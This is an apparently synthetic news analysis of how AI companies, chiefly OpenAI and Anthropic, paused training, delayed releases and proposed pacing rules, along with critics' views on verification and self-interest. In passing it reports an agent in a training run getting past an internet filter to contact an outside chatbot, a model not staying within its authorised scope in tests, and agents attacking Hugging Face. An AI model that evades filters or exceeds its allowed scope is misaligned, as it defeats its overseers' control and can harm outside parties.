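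### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

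On September 20, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

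Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, but Anthropic says its own delay did not. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic has meanwhile found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow.

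Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. In the example above, where a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, this wait would add less than five days. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But Amodei concedes in a note, reported in Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, that smaller-scale work is continuing and should recover some of the lost time.

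Neither company stopped selling better models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. It has since put new general releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that both companies answered the apparent contradiction by saying they meant to moderate the pace of the work, not stop it. That is consistent with what they promised, but they haven't published the schedule they promised to slow down, so it is very hard to show whether they have broken the promise.

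#### What outsiders can verify

A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened. Nobody else saw the original November date or will see training begin. The best evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, filed on October 26, in which the company wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for "more than a month". False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic believes the company moved something.

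| Action | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Very little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether it releases the model, but not the tests behind the decision |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | The statement in its prospectus, but not the dates |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Nothing, unless an evaluator inspects the records and reports on them |
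| Anthropic's hold on general releases | Whether new models appear |
| METR's access to Anthropic | METR's published findings |

METR staff were embedded at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. In a report on November 5, they estimated that Anthropic's own use of AI accounted for about 80% of the recent speed-up in its progress on well-specified tasks. Outsiders could not have worked this out from released models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

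Evaluators with this access could also check compliance with the 14-day rule, since a company can record which computing jobs use a new model. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check or publish those records, an omission that would be easy to fix.

### Google, Meta and open-weight models

Google has been less restrained in its releases. Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's September call, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Releases aren't a good measure of how fast a company trains, and Google may have slowed something that outsiders can't see. But a company that says it supports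 pacing without saying what it has slowed gives its competitors no reason to slow down too.

Zuckerberg at least doesn't claim to want a common slowdown. He thinks commercial incentives make one unnecessary, which is reasonable when the harm falls on customers, who can leave. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on others. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have prevented the agents' attack by choosing another company's products over OpenAI's.

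In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed a letter in favour of open-weight models. Such models would be difficult to combine with a waiting period, because competitors can use a new model for research the day it is published, even if its developer is still waiting. A law could make developers wait before publishing too, but that would delay outside researchers who want to study the model's safety. This makes Microsoft's position awkward, since it also supports OpenAI's effort to set common limits.

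### Whether the proposals serve the companies

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days later. In September, Karpf (2026) had argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and that Amodei was very worried about AI but not enough to delay the listing. Karpf granted that the concern might be genuine, but said a company's moral concerns and its financial interests can't be relied on to agree.

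Tech Trenches lists a series of Anthropic warnings issued around the time of a product launch or financing event. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic launches products often. It released models on September 1, September 22 and November 9, so every day between the first and last of those dates was within 24 days of a launch.

The share price doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on November 25 and rose 5% to 11% on the day of the essay, depending on when reporters checked. But MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forces some funds to buy it. Investors had also been able to read about the training delay for five weeks in the prospectus, where Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

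A leaked draft bill is better evidence of self-interest. Politico reported in October that Anthropic was promoting a bill in Congress under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy official soon said the company would revise the part about state law. Six weeks after the Politico report, Amodei said publicly that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. The company may have changed its mind under criticism, but until it publishes a new bill, it is unclear how much of the essay it is prepared to lobby for.

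#### Incumbents and newcomers

The American Conservative says pacing would create a cartel, applying the accelerationists' complaint about incumbents. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A start-up couldn't spend $200 million a year on that. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, adds that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

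The cost of evaluators is a good reason for the government to pay them. The argument is weaker against the waiting period, because Amodei would apply his law only to companies at or near the frontier, and the waiting period only to models much more capable than before. A newcomer still catching up might never have to wait, while Anthropic would have to wait every time it moved ahead.

The American Conservative also doubts that the evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The connection is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose Anthropic's evaluators, though it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong. A law could improve on a voluntary commitment by requiring this.

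Amodei wrote in September that whenever Anthropic argued for rules, people accused it of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. His main reply is that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In October, he gave the example of Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. A four-month delay would be a large sacrifice for a company that only wanted to look cautious. But Anthropic chose which examples to give, and outsiders can't see the occasions when it decided not to wait.

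### Whether the steps are too small

Other critics think Amodei should have asked for much more. Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by saying Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's earlier call for coordination was genuine and that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

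Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". That matters because Amodei hopes to improve the industry through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become much more interested in it. This sounds like a good way to spread practices that are easy to adopt, but companies seem less likely to copy a long delay just to hire a few more researchers.

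Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. Leading may still be worthwhile if the practices Anthropic spreads by doing so are nearly sufficient, but not if they are far from sufficient, as Mowshowitz believes. A six-week delay can't settle the question, because nobody has shown how much safer it will make the next model.

Amodei responds to calls for a pause by arguing that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that stopping would deprive people of great benefits and that democracies can't let authoritarian states build AI first. He agrees with his critics that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, so he is asking for a law. OpenAI similarly says it needs shared standards because it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies are doing the same.

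Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they asked every other frontier company to make the same commitment. Amodei promised to stop if he decides that nobody can build AI safely. Neither commitment specifies what evidence would be enough to trigger it.
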